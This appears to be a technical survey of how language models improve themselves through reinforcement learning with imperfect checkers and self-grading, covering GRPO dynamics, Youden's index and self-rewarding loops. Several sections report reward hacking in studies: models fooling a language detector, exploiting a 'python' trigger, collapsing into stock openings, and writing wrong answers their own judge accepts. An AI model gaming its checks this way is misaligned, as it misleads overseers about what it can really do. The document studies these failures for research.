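The four models that started below 20% on MATH gained at least nine points there and less than one point on AIME. A developer who looked only at AIME would have concluded that training had failed. *DeepSeek-R1* names AIME as the main validation test for its small-model trials, so the choice of test may explain part of the difference. Success rates on the training problems would help settle the matter, but the paper does not report them for those trials.

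The starting MATH score also predicts the gain on AIME better than model size does. Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters ended well ahead of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Zeng and colleagues note that the Qwen models had seen a lot of synthetic data in pretraining and could already follow instructions and check their work. For its successful run, DeepSeek tried to rule out a similar advantage by choosing a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before the first reasoning models, so it could not have learned from their solutions.

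Even so, a larger model does not always end up ahead. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it for a small public reproduction of DeepSeek's method. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 57.7% on Countdown when trained with a reliable checker, while one with 3 billion reached only 53.5%. The larger model improved at first and then declined. The paper suggests but does not confirm that the cause was a numerical mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them.

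### When successes exist but the model still collapses

Zeng and colleagues also trained Mistral-v0.1 on three sets of problems of increasing difficulty, and it did worse on each harder set. On the hardest set, it rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate.

A shortage of successful groups does not fully account for this. If the model had a success rate of only 1% on every hard problem, one pass over 8,000 problems with eight attempts each would still give about 600 groups with a success, far more than the puzzle models needed. The real successes were probably concentrated on a few problems, but a shortage of successes would explain only a stall, and the model also got worse.

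Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, propose that when most attempts in a group fail, training mainly pushes the model away from the tokens it wrote. With few successes to direct the lost probability toward particular tokens, it spreads over the whole vocabulary, and the output becomes more and more random. If they are right, a real run needs enough successes within its groups to offset the failures, as well as enough successful groups overall.

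### Ways to lower the threshold

The simplest way to get more successes is a larger budget. DeepSeek's main run made about 5.3 million attempts. At that scale, a success rate of one in 150,000 would give 35 successful groups, which would be enough if the puzzle threshold carried over. No one has shown that it does. Other methods get more out of the same number of attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives harder problems more weight in training. When a model with 360 million parameters was trained this way on school word problems, more problems continued to get at least one correct attempt than with GRPO. The method still learns nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails.

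Partial credit lets training distinguish between failed attempts. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it produces a complete solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If a checker could grade every step and the model could retry each failed step, it would need about two tries per step, or 20 in all. Foster and colleagues prove a version of this result under extra assumptions about the model.

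Checking individual steps is difficult in practice. DeepSeek tried training a model to grade them but gave up because it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model in training learned to exploit the grader. Rewarding format can also do harm. Zeng and colleagues compared their plain reward with one that penalised answers outside a required format. The penalty also applied to correct answers, and Llama-3.1 collapsed when trained with it.

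Hints raise the success rate directly, as rationalization did for GPT-J's arithmetic. *POPE* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning by giving the model privileged guidance on hard problems during exploration. It defines a problem as hard if the model solves it in almost none of up to 128 attempts. *POPE* argues that without this help, a model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

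Shi and colleagues derive hints from the model's own failures. After a failed attempt, the model reads the feedback, such as an error message, identifies where it went wrong and tries again from that point. The training example joins the original beginning to the corrected ending and leaves out the hint, so the model has to learn the correction itself. They also multiply the scores of successful attempts, by a factor of three in most tests, to offset the many failures. Their relative improvements over other methods ranged from 5% to 52% on mathematics problems and on tasks such as navigating a simulated house.

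Some developers give the model worked examples before or during reinforcement learning. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a model that generates videos of paths through mazes had a success rate near zero, and reinforcement learning gave poor results until the model had trained on example solutions. *S-GRPO* (2026) mixes such supervision into reinforcement learning for models that answer questions about images.

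In *Plan Before Search* (2026), one round of fine-tuning on examples from a small model was enough to start the loop in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Examples from a 72-billion-parameter model could make later training unstable, apparently because the smaller models could not reproduce them reliably. Too much imitation can also hurt. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small on short human-style solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. Compared with no fine-tuning, this gave the model a higher starting score but a lower final one, especially after 500 steps.

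Easier problems raise the number of successful groups without changing the model. The developers in *What Broke & Why* recovered from their 156 wasted steps this way. They also added a check before each run that the groups contained both right and wrong attempts. *GanitLLM* (2026), on mathematics in Bengali, found that training on problems in order of difficulty helped most on the harder of two tests, where plain GRPO stopped improving. On the easier test, plain GRPO eventually caught up.

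Problems can also be too easy. Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which started at 64.6% on MATH, did best on the hardest of Zeng and colleagues' three sets and worst on the easiest. The hardest set made Mistral-v0.1, a model of the same size, collapse.

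## Checkers that make mistakes

Most programming tasks have no single correct answer, so checkers run tests instead, and these can accept a program with a bug. Comparing final answers can also go wrong, for instance when the key has "1/2" and a checker that compares text character by character rejects "0.5".

A checker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts at a higher rate than correct ones.

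*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on 500 competition problems. A checker with fixed rules for comparing answers rejected 10.4% of correct attempts and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct attempts and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

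### What filtering does to the training data

Suppose a model's success rate is *a*. By Bayes' rule, the share of correct attempts among those the checker accepts is

a × TPR ÷ (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR).

The denominator is the checker's average acceptance rate over all attempts. It is smaller than TPR exactly when FPR is smaller than TPR. Filtering therefore makes the data more accurate than the model exactly when J is positive, for any model success rate strictly between 0 and 100%.

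If a model makes 1,000 attempts and gets 30% right, a checker that accepts 80% of the right attempts and 60% of the wrong ones keeps 240 right and 420 wrong, so 36% of the kept data is correct. If the checker accepts 90% of the wrong attempts instead, it keeps 630 of them, and only 28% of the kept data is correct, which is worse than training on all the attempts, 30% of which are correct.

Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by TPR ÷ FPR. If training reproduced the kept data exactly and the checker's rates never changed, the first checker would raise the model's accuracy from 30% to 50% in three rounds and to 88% in ten. The second would lower it from 30% to 12% in ten rounds. With a fixed external checker like these, the model improves if TPR exceeds FPR, whatever its starting accuracy.

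J gives the direction of the change but not its size. A checker that accepts 30% of right attempts and no wrong ones has a J of 0.3, and so does one that accepts all right attempts and 70% of wrong ones. From the same 1,000 attempts, 300 of them right, the first keeps 90, all correct, and the second keeps 790, of which 38% are correct. More sampling can make up for the correct attempts a checker rejects, but it can't remove the wrong ones it accepts. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested this on models that train on their own filtered code by changing only the filter, and attributed the difference in results to the share of accepted programs that were correct.

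However, *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that strict filtering with synthetic tests can hurt, and that a lower pass mark recovers useful data. When every test must be passed, a single faulty test can exclude a correct program.

### The equation for a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning also trains on the rejected attempts, so the Bayes calculation does not cover it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for GRPO. The paper treats the model's behaviour on one problem as a choice between a right and a wrong answer, where p is the probability of a wrong answer.

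1. The average reward is TPR − J × p. Call it q. Since each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. Right attempts earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation, their average scores differ by J ÷ σ.
3. A single adjustable number z sets p, through p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Averaged over right and wrong attempts, training pushes z by −p(1 − p) × J ÷ σ.
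4. A small change in z moves p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Putting these together, with η for the learning rate,

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if J is below 0. If J is 0, nothing changes on average. The rate is also zero at p = 1, so a model that never succeeds keeps failing under any checker, which is the cold-start problem again.

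The model that is right 30% of the time learns about five times slower with the checker whose rates are 80% and 60% than with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, checker errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up.

The equation also implies that weak and strong models need different kinds of checker. The table gives the speed of learning relative to the speed with a perfect checker.

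| Model's success rate | Checker accepts 10% of wrong attempts | Checker rejects 10% of correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 95% |
| 1% | 29% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 29% |

All these checkers have a J of 0.9. The difference comes from the large scores GRPO gives to rare successes. A lone correct attempt in a group of 16 scores +3.87, but if two wrong attempts also pass, all three score +2.08. Wrongly accepted attempts therefore cause most of the harm when a model rarely succeeds. A checker that would hardly slow a better model could push one that is just above its competence threshold below it.

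### The test on Python tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the equation with Qwen2.5-3B, a public 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to get the true verdict on each program, then flipped verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. They ran GRPO with groups of eight for 1,410 steps, five times per setting, without a penalty for drifting from the base model. The score is the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, which started at about 12.8%. The last column applies the equation at that starting success rate, with a perfect checker set to 1.

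| J | FPR | Correct attempts rejected | Final score | Change in points | Early speed from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The equation correctly predicts the sign in every row, and that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at this level. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found false acceptances more harmful, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average score under GRPO fell from 48.4% to 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of correct attempts, and to 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

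The speeds fit less well. The equation gives equal speeds for J = 0.7 and for J = 0.3 without false acceptances, but the gains were 5.8 and 3.2 points, respectively. One likely reason is that the equation assumes large groups. With 70% of correct attempts rejected, only about a quarter of groups of eight would contain any reward.

The mismatch is bigger at J = −0.1, where the model should have lost about half a point by moving at 7% of full speed in the wrong direction, but lost nearly all of its score. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer answers, which run past the length limit and earn nothing, and that this lowers J further. Their runs ended while scores were still rising, so they did not test whether noisy and clean training reach the same end point.

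Many training recipes penalize drift from the base model. With this penalty, the model should instead settle at a point between its starting level and the extreme, and that point depends on J. Checker errors should then lower the final accuracy even with unlimited training, but a slightly negative J should no longer destroy the model.

The neutral case has an exception. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its score on competition problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the limit GRPO sets on each step favours solution styles the model already tends to use. Another is that the model had seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of their text. The gains largely vanished on a newer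 competition, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

### How much random error a loop can take

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. They sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group. With a 20% chance of reversal, the late-training score stayed within a point of the 89.0% reached without reversals, and with a 30% chance it was 2.0 points lower. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than a point.

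Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every score in it, so a 20% chance of reversal shrinks the average signal to 60% of its original size without changing its direction. Errors on individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they cut the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, though that figure comes from only two runs.

Tolerance for checker errors also depends on the base model. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on competition problems even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30%, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the equation predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the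 published tolerance for errors may be partly specific to Qwen models.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors don't depend on what the model writes, but real checkers tend to err on particular kinds of answer, and a model can learn to write more answers of those kinds. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

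| The checker's error | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | Rose later, to a similar level |
| Rejected correct answers written in English | Rose much later |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Stalled below the clean run |
| Accepted close answers on one side of the right one only | Ended lower still |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled below the clean run |
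| Accepted anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

The models got around the wrongful rejections. The Qwen model answered in Chinese instead of English, and the other model repeated English words until the language detector misclassified its text. The wrongful acceptances were harder to recover from. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the reward no longer gave a training signal.

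A low error rate at the start did not prevent worse results. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer let through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but it led to a worse result, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

The "python" case contradicts the rule that a positive J is enough. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. But the "python" checker accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was always 100% and J could never fall below 0.

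An invented example shows how this can happen. A model writes a plain calculation 80% of the time and is right in half of those attempts. The other 20% of the time it writes code-like text and is right in a tenth of them, so its overall accuracy is 42%. The checker accepts every right answer and everything that looks like code, so it accepts 60 attempts in 100, of which 42 are right. J is 0.69, and filtering has raised the correct share from 42% to 70%. But the model can learn which style to use much more easily than it can learn to avoid arithmetic slips. If it learns only the mix of styles in the accepted attempts, it writes code-like text a third of the time and its accuracy drops to 37%. Over further rounds its accuracy approaches 10%.

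The Bayes calculation is still correct about the data here, but the assumption that training reproduces the data's accuracy fails. A loop improves the model only if the habits the checker accepts most often are also the ones that most often lead to right answers.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and appeared with wrong answers led to collapse. Common phrases that appeared with right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers faded and did no damage. Using a true checker on one step in ten mostly turned plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

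A more capable model gains less from exploiting a checker but is better able to do so. If the plain calculations in the example were right 95% of the time, the code-like style would gain only about 5% in relative odds per round, because the plain calculations would be rewarded nearly as often. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that models exploit a checker most readily when legitimate reward is scarce. They also note that a model too weak to produce the trigger cannot exploit the checker, so a loop could look safe on a small model and fail on a more capable one.

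### Checkers that fall behind the model

A checker's error rates can also get worse because the model's mistakes become harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, found that checkers working without a reference answer accepted 32% of wrong attempts from weak models and 83% from strong ones. If such a checker accepted 80% of correct attempts throughout, its J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, so a loop that started well would begin to harm the model once the model had improved enough. Zhou and colleagues used fixed sets of solutions, but Gupta and Joshi also cite declines during training. When a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend. For checkers that compare answers with a reference, Gupta and Joshi call the decline a hypothesis.

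Results from training with other models as checkers are consistent with this concern. Instead of running tests, Plesner and colleagues had a model predict whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter checker, the best score was 87.1%, close to the clean run's 90.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, it was 70.4%, well above the base model's 48.7%. Each score with a model checker comes from a single run.

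Gupta and Joshi also report a case from Zhao and colleagues in which a model learned to produce stock openings that its checker approved, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A model that grades its own attempts may also make the same errors as a checker that it makes as a solver.

### Weak test suites

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the errors of a test suite that developers use, rather than artificially injected errors. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems, for 400 steps and with five runs per condition. One condition rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem instead of the original tests. Zhang chose the main analysis and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 points, before running the experiment.

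On new problems, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this had no visible effect on what the model could do.

That average combines problems with very different rates. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 attempts per problem from the base model and marked the 77 problems on which some attempts passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those problems, 45.9% of the attempts that earned a reward during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Zhang then audited all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests and judged about 48% to contain real bugs (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected.

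The equation applies to each problem separately, so J can be good on average even if the reward favors incorrect attempts on some problems. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, the reward reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests.

Yet these programs' share of the rewarded attempts stayed flat over 400 steps, and it did not grow in separate 800-step runs with two other model families. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. On the problem with the most confirmed bugs, all 55 wrong programs were different, which may be why no single trick spread from problem to problem as "python" did.

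It is unclear whether the weak tests did lasting damage on the affected kind of problem. On new problems with similarly weak tests, the model trained on the original suite finished 1.60 points behind, but in a second model family the difference was in the opposite direction. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs.

Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded attempts, and 16 samples per problem are enough to find most of the weak tests. But such an audit finds only the mistakes that the base model already makes. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker tried to get a wrong repair past the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt each, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

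## Models that grade their own answers

Many tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, have no answer key or tests that a program could use to check the result. For these tasks, a developer can have the model grade its own attempts. The model then needs to be able to judge answers as well as produce them, and self-improvement can fail if it lacks either ability.

### The self-rewarding loop

The best-known version comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Developers usually train a separate reward model on human preferences and then freeze it, so it cannot improve along with the model it grades. Yuan and colleagues gave both jobs to one model. A round has four steps:

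1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model reads each answer alongside a written rubric and gives it a score.
3. A program pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt.
4. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, and the updated model both writes and grades in the next round.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reprints a rubric of this kind, which awards up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The model writes a brief justification before giving the score.

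The training method in step 4 is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). For each pair, it lowers the loss

−log σ(β × (L_preferred − L_other)),

where L is how much the log-probability of an answer has changed since the start of the round, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the model makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the other half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the comparison, so if both answers are bad, training still favors the one with the higher score.

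Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds of training on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It then scored higher than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a separate model compares answers with those of a reference model. They also reported that it became better at grading, and they suggested that models might keep improving at both answering and grading.

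Later work found that the gains shrink after a few rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the loop on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, adding a control on answer length. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds. The model also had some outside help, because it first learned to grade from answers that people had ranked.

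A win rate also measures whether another model prefers the answers, not whether they are correct. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods focus on following instructions and do poorly in mathematics, and proposes grading individual steps instead of whole answers.

### Measuring what self-grading adds

A rise in scores after training can come from several things, such as longer answers or better formatting. Song and colleagues isolated the contribution of the grading by measuring it before any training. Their *generation-verification gap* is

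gap(f, g) = A(f filtered by g) − A(f),

where f is the model that writes the attempts, g is the model that grades them, and A is accuracy. In self-grading, f and g are the same model. If 50% of a model's attempts are correct, and 54% of those it grades highly are correct, the gap is four points.

When the grader only accepts or rejects, the gap follows from the Bayes calculation for imperfect checkers. For a single problem with success rate *a*, it is

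gap = a × (1 − a) × J ÷ q,

where J is Youden's index and q is the share of attempts the grader accepts. As with any checker, filtering helps only when J is positive.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however well it grades. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement, 1 − a, where a is the initial accuracy, and averages the results. A rise from 90% to 92% on a problem is a relative gap of 20%.

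They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several public families, using the versions before instruction training. Each model made 128 attempts at each of 1,320 GSM8K questions and 5,000 MATH questions, and graded each attempt once. They compared three kinds of grading:

- The model labels an attempt "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gives to "Correct" serves as the score.
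- The model writes a short review and ends with a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- The model compares attempts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

The table gives some of their results on GSM8K. Results in the label column come from keeping the top fifth of attempts at each question, and those in the review columns come from keeping attempts that score at least 8.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, label | Gap, review | Relative gap, review |
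|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 points | 0.0 points | −0.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 11.6% | +2.2 | +0.3 | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion | 26.2% | +3.4 | +0.6 | 1.6% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 48.4% | +4.9 | +3.4 | 12.2% |
| Qwen-1.5, 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5, 72 billion | 74.6% | +4.8 | +2.5 | 15.0% |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, saying that the first three models in the table have a gap of zero or less under nearly all grading methods. Their full results clearly support this only for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. The other two mostly had positive gaps, though these were below one point when the models wrote reviews.

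The first two models also had almost the same accuracy, yet filtering by label helped one and hurt the other. Even a model that solved 64% of the questions lost 5.6 points with one grading method and gained 1.7 with another. The threshold for self-grading therefore depends on both the model and the grading method, not on accuracy alone.

### How the gap grows with model size

With written reviews, the relative gap generally rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in that computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap, an amount that differs between model families. Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion parameters was an exception, with a relative gap of 5.5% compared with 6.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The trend disappeared in two of the three instruction-trained families they tried, and the absolute gap showed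 no clear trend.

Part of the rise could reflect better solving instead of better judging. Dividing the formula for the gap by 1 − a gives a relative gap of a × J ÷ q. For a grader that always accepts 80% of correct attempts and 60% of wrong ones, the relative gap is 9% when the model is right 30% of the time and 21% when the model is right 80% of the time. The relative gap can therefore grow with model size even if judging ability doesn't.

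Song and colleagues found cleaner evidence that larger models judge better. When they kept the model that wrote the attempts fixed and changed only the grader, larger graders produced larger gaps. When they kept the grader fixed, larger writers produced smaller gaps. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 graders with 15 writers and found a likely reason. Weak models more often make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, that are easy to reject. A larger model that grades its own answers is therefore a better judge, but its mistakes are harder to catch.

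### Why solving and judging can come apart

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* reports that models are typically better at picking a good attempt than at producing one. But the difference varies greatly between tasks.

Song and colleagues tested 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters got 8.8% of its attempts right, and filtering them by its own grades raised this to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version got 2.1% right and gained nothing from filtering. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, both with 70 billion parameters, had almost the same accuracy before filtering, at 1.6% and 1.7%, but only Llama-3.1 graded its own grids well enough to benefit. Filtering raised its accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered Llama-3's by 0.8.

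On trivia questions, by contrast, neither filter changed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's accuracy of 41.5% by more than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that judging a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that gives a wrong answer has little basis for rejecting that answer.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate this explanation. They invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight models from four families on sentences stating them. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. This gap closed as training continued, except in one small model. Later training on unrelated facts damaged the models' recall of the invented facts much more than their recognition of them.

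The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues asked models to accept a true statement and reject a false one that the models hadn't written. In a self-grading loop, the model has to reject the wrong answer it finds most plausible. The Davidson results also suggest that the gap between recognising a fact and recalling it exists only within a certain range of exposure to that fact. With less exposure, the model can't recognise the fact, and with more, it already answers correctly.

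Training can also leave a model unable to choose between answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated version, the models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one, so their grading could not show which was right.

### Knights and Knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a study from Google, reports the clearest test of whether self-grading requires a minimum accuracy. The study used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is which from their statements. A program can generate puzzles with a single correct solution and make them harder by adding people.

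The researchers normally had the model make eight attempts at each puzzle and judge each attempt 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, they labelled an attempt correct if at least 60% of its judgments were positive and wrong if at least 60% were negative, and discarded the rest. They then paired attempts labelled correct with attempts labelled wrong and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained models with true labels. They trained the Gemma models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

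| Model | Accuracy before | After self-grading | After one round of true labels | Share of the true-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |

The Gemma figures after self-grading are the best results from four thresholds. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the other three thresholds lowered accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%, so the 0.6-point gain is probably partly due to choosing the best result.

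The study's suggested minimum of about 30% accuracy fits these results, but so would any threshold between 17% and 31%, and the model at 17% comes from a different family. A gradual rise instead of a threshold would fit about as well. The study also acknowledges that other researchers have improved models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters by self-training.

The 30% figure is also an average over the whole test, including puzzles much harder than the training ones. On puzzles with two or three people, the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter Gemma models started at 20.9% and 62.0%. The loop's signal came from these puzzles, so if the threshold depends on success at the training problems, it lies between those two values for the Gemma family. A run on a model between these two would narrow the range much more than the run on the 12-billion-parameter model does.

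The study also tested each model's judging directly on 50 correct and 50 wrong attempts. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model accepted 26 of the correct attempts and 21 of the wrong ones, for a Youden's index of 0.10. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 correct and 15 wrong attempts, for an index of 0.02. With so few attempts, the uncertainty in each index is about 0.2 either way, so the results don't show that either model judged better than chance or that one judged better than the other.

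Taken at face value, these rates and each model's starting accuracy on the training puzzles imply that about 67% of the attempts the larger model labelled correct were correct, compared with 57% of those it labelled wrong. For the smaller model, the shares were 22% and 20%, so most of the attempts it learned to prefer were wrong, and they were hardly better than the ones it learned to avoid.

After one round, the larger model's index rose to 0.44 and the smaller one's to 0.14. Better judging should have made the next round more productive, but the larger model's gains shrank over three rounds, with accuracy rising from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%. The measured improvement in judging may partly reflect familiarity, since the test attempts were on training puzzles. The share of puzzles the larger model could solve in at least one of 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%, so the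 loop mostly made it more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

### When the grader also gives advice

The same study also had the judge explain what was wrong so that the model could revise its attempt. Each pair then consisted of an attempt the judge rejected and a revision it accepted. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% this way, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2%, slightly above its result without revision, while the 1-billion-parameter model stayed at 7.8%.

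Revision helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. In a sample of 100 attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. For the smallest model, the two numbers were close, especially on harder puzzles. Asking a weak model for more detailed feedback therefore does not make up for its lack of judgment.

A model's accuracy as a judge also depends on how its instructions are worded. When the researchers tried different judging instructions with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 60 puzzles, its average accuracy ranged from 68% with instructions written specially for the puzzles to 90% with one of the general-purpose versions. Part of an apparent competence threshold may therefore come from the instructions and disappear when a developer rewrites them.

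A model that judges answers well may still improve only a little. On MATH, the 4-billion-parameter model agreed on 81% to 89% of attempts with a stronger judge that had the true answers, compared with 53% to 60% on the puzzles. Yet training on 20,000 samples from a broad set of reasoning problems raised its score on 500 MATH problems only from 75.8% to 77.4%. The model started with less room to improve, and the training set included proofs and open-ended questions that it may have judged less well.

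### What happens over repeated rounds

Song and colleagues repeated their loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. Larger models may start with more to gain from self-grading, but in this experiment they didn't keep gaining for longer. With labels instead of reviews, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap vanished after one round.

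To test why variety shrinks over these rounds, they also replaced the model's own grades. When they graded against the true answers, the chance of finding at least one correct solution among many attempts did not decline. It still declined when a 72-billion-parameter model graded the 7-billion-parameter one. The likely cause is that an imperfect grader accepts certain wrong answers, and training makes the model produce them more often until it stops producing the correct ones.

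Combining different ways of grading can remove some of these errors. Keeping only attempts that passed all three filters gave Qwen-2 7B a gap of 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single filter. Combining the filters helped because they made partly different mistakes, but it did not help every model.

A model can also learn to write wrong answers that its own grader accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K against their own verdicts, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. By the end, the judge must have accepted at least 92% of wrong answers, so its Youden's index was at most 0.08.

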